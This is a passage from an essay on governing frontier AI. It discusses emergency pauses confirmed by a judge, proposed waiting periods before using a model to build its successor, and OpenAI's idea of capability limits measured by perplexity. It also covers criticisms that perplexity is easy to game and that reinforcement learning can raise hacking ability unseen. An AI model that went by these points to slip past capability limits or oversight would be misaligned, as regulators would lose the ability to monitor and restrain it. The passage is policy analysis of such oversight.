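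Combining the two would suit this case better than using either alone. The Secretary, or preferably a more independent official, could pause the model at once on limited evidence, and a judge would have to confirm the pause within, say, two weeks. The judge would be instructed to weigh the danger of release as well as the harm from delay. This would allow quick action without leaving a politician in sole charge for long, but it would also give a company with good lawyers an early chance to overturn the pause.

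### Speed limits and capability limits

Anthropic's position has moved since October. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Giving evaluators the same access as employees would directly address their dependence on what a company chooses to show them.

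Amodei's proposed speed limit is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh notes that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The difference is a fair indication of how long a company thinks it can wait when acting alone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

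OpenAI's leaders made their own proposal on the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

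They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. For each word, one takes the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next and converts it into bits of surprise:

perplexity = 2^(average surprise), where surprise = −log₂(probability)

If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals were 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models that predict better have generally been more capable.

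Perplexity has advantages as a basis for oversight. It is a single number that anyone with access to the model can easily calculate, and companies could use it to compare models without revealing a dangerous prompt. It is also the closest thing yet to an inflation rate for AI, though it measures ability and not safety. A limit based on perplexity would apply before a model's particular dangers were known, which would help in cases like the drug-research model, where the evidence about misuse arrives too late.

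Kaplan's December article contains the main criticisms. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error at tasks. A model trained this way can become much better at hacking without getting better at predicting text. A regulator would learn more about the virus risk from the three successes out of 20 than from a perplexity of 4.

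The proposal also leaves most of the institutional questions open, including who chooses the limits, and therefore the acceptable risk, who judges whether the safeguards are adequate, and who stops a company that goes ahead without them. If the companies fill these roles themselves, the plan is self-governance by an industry instead of by single firms. Like other industry-wide pledges, it might weaken public demand for a law. A public body could fill each role using the same measure. It would need the power to inspect unreleased models, because a company could exceed a limit in its own laboratory months before anyone outside could measure it.
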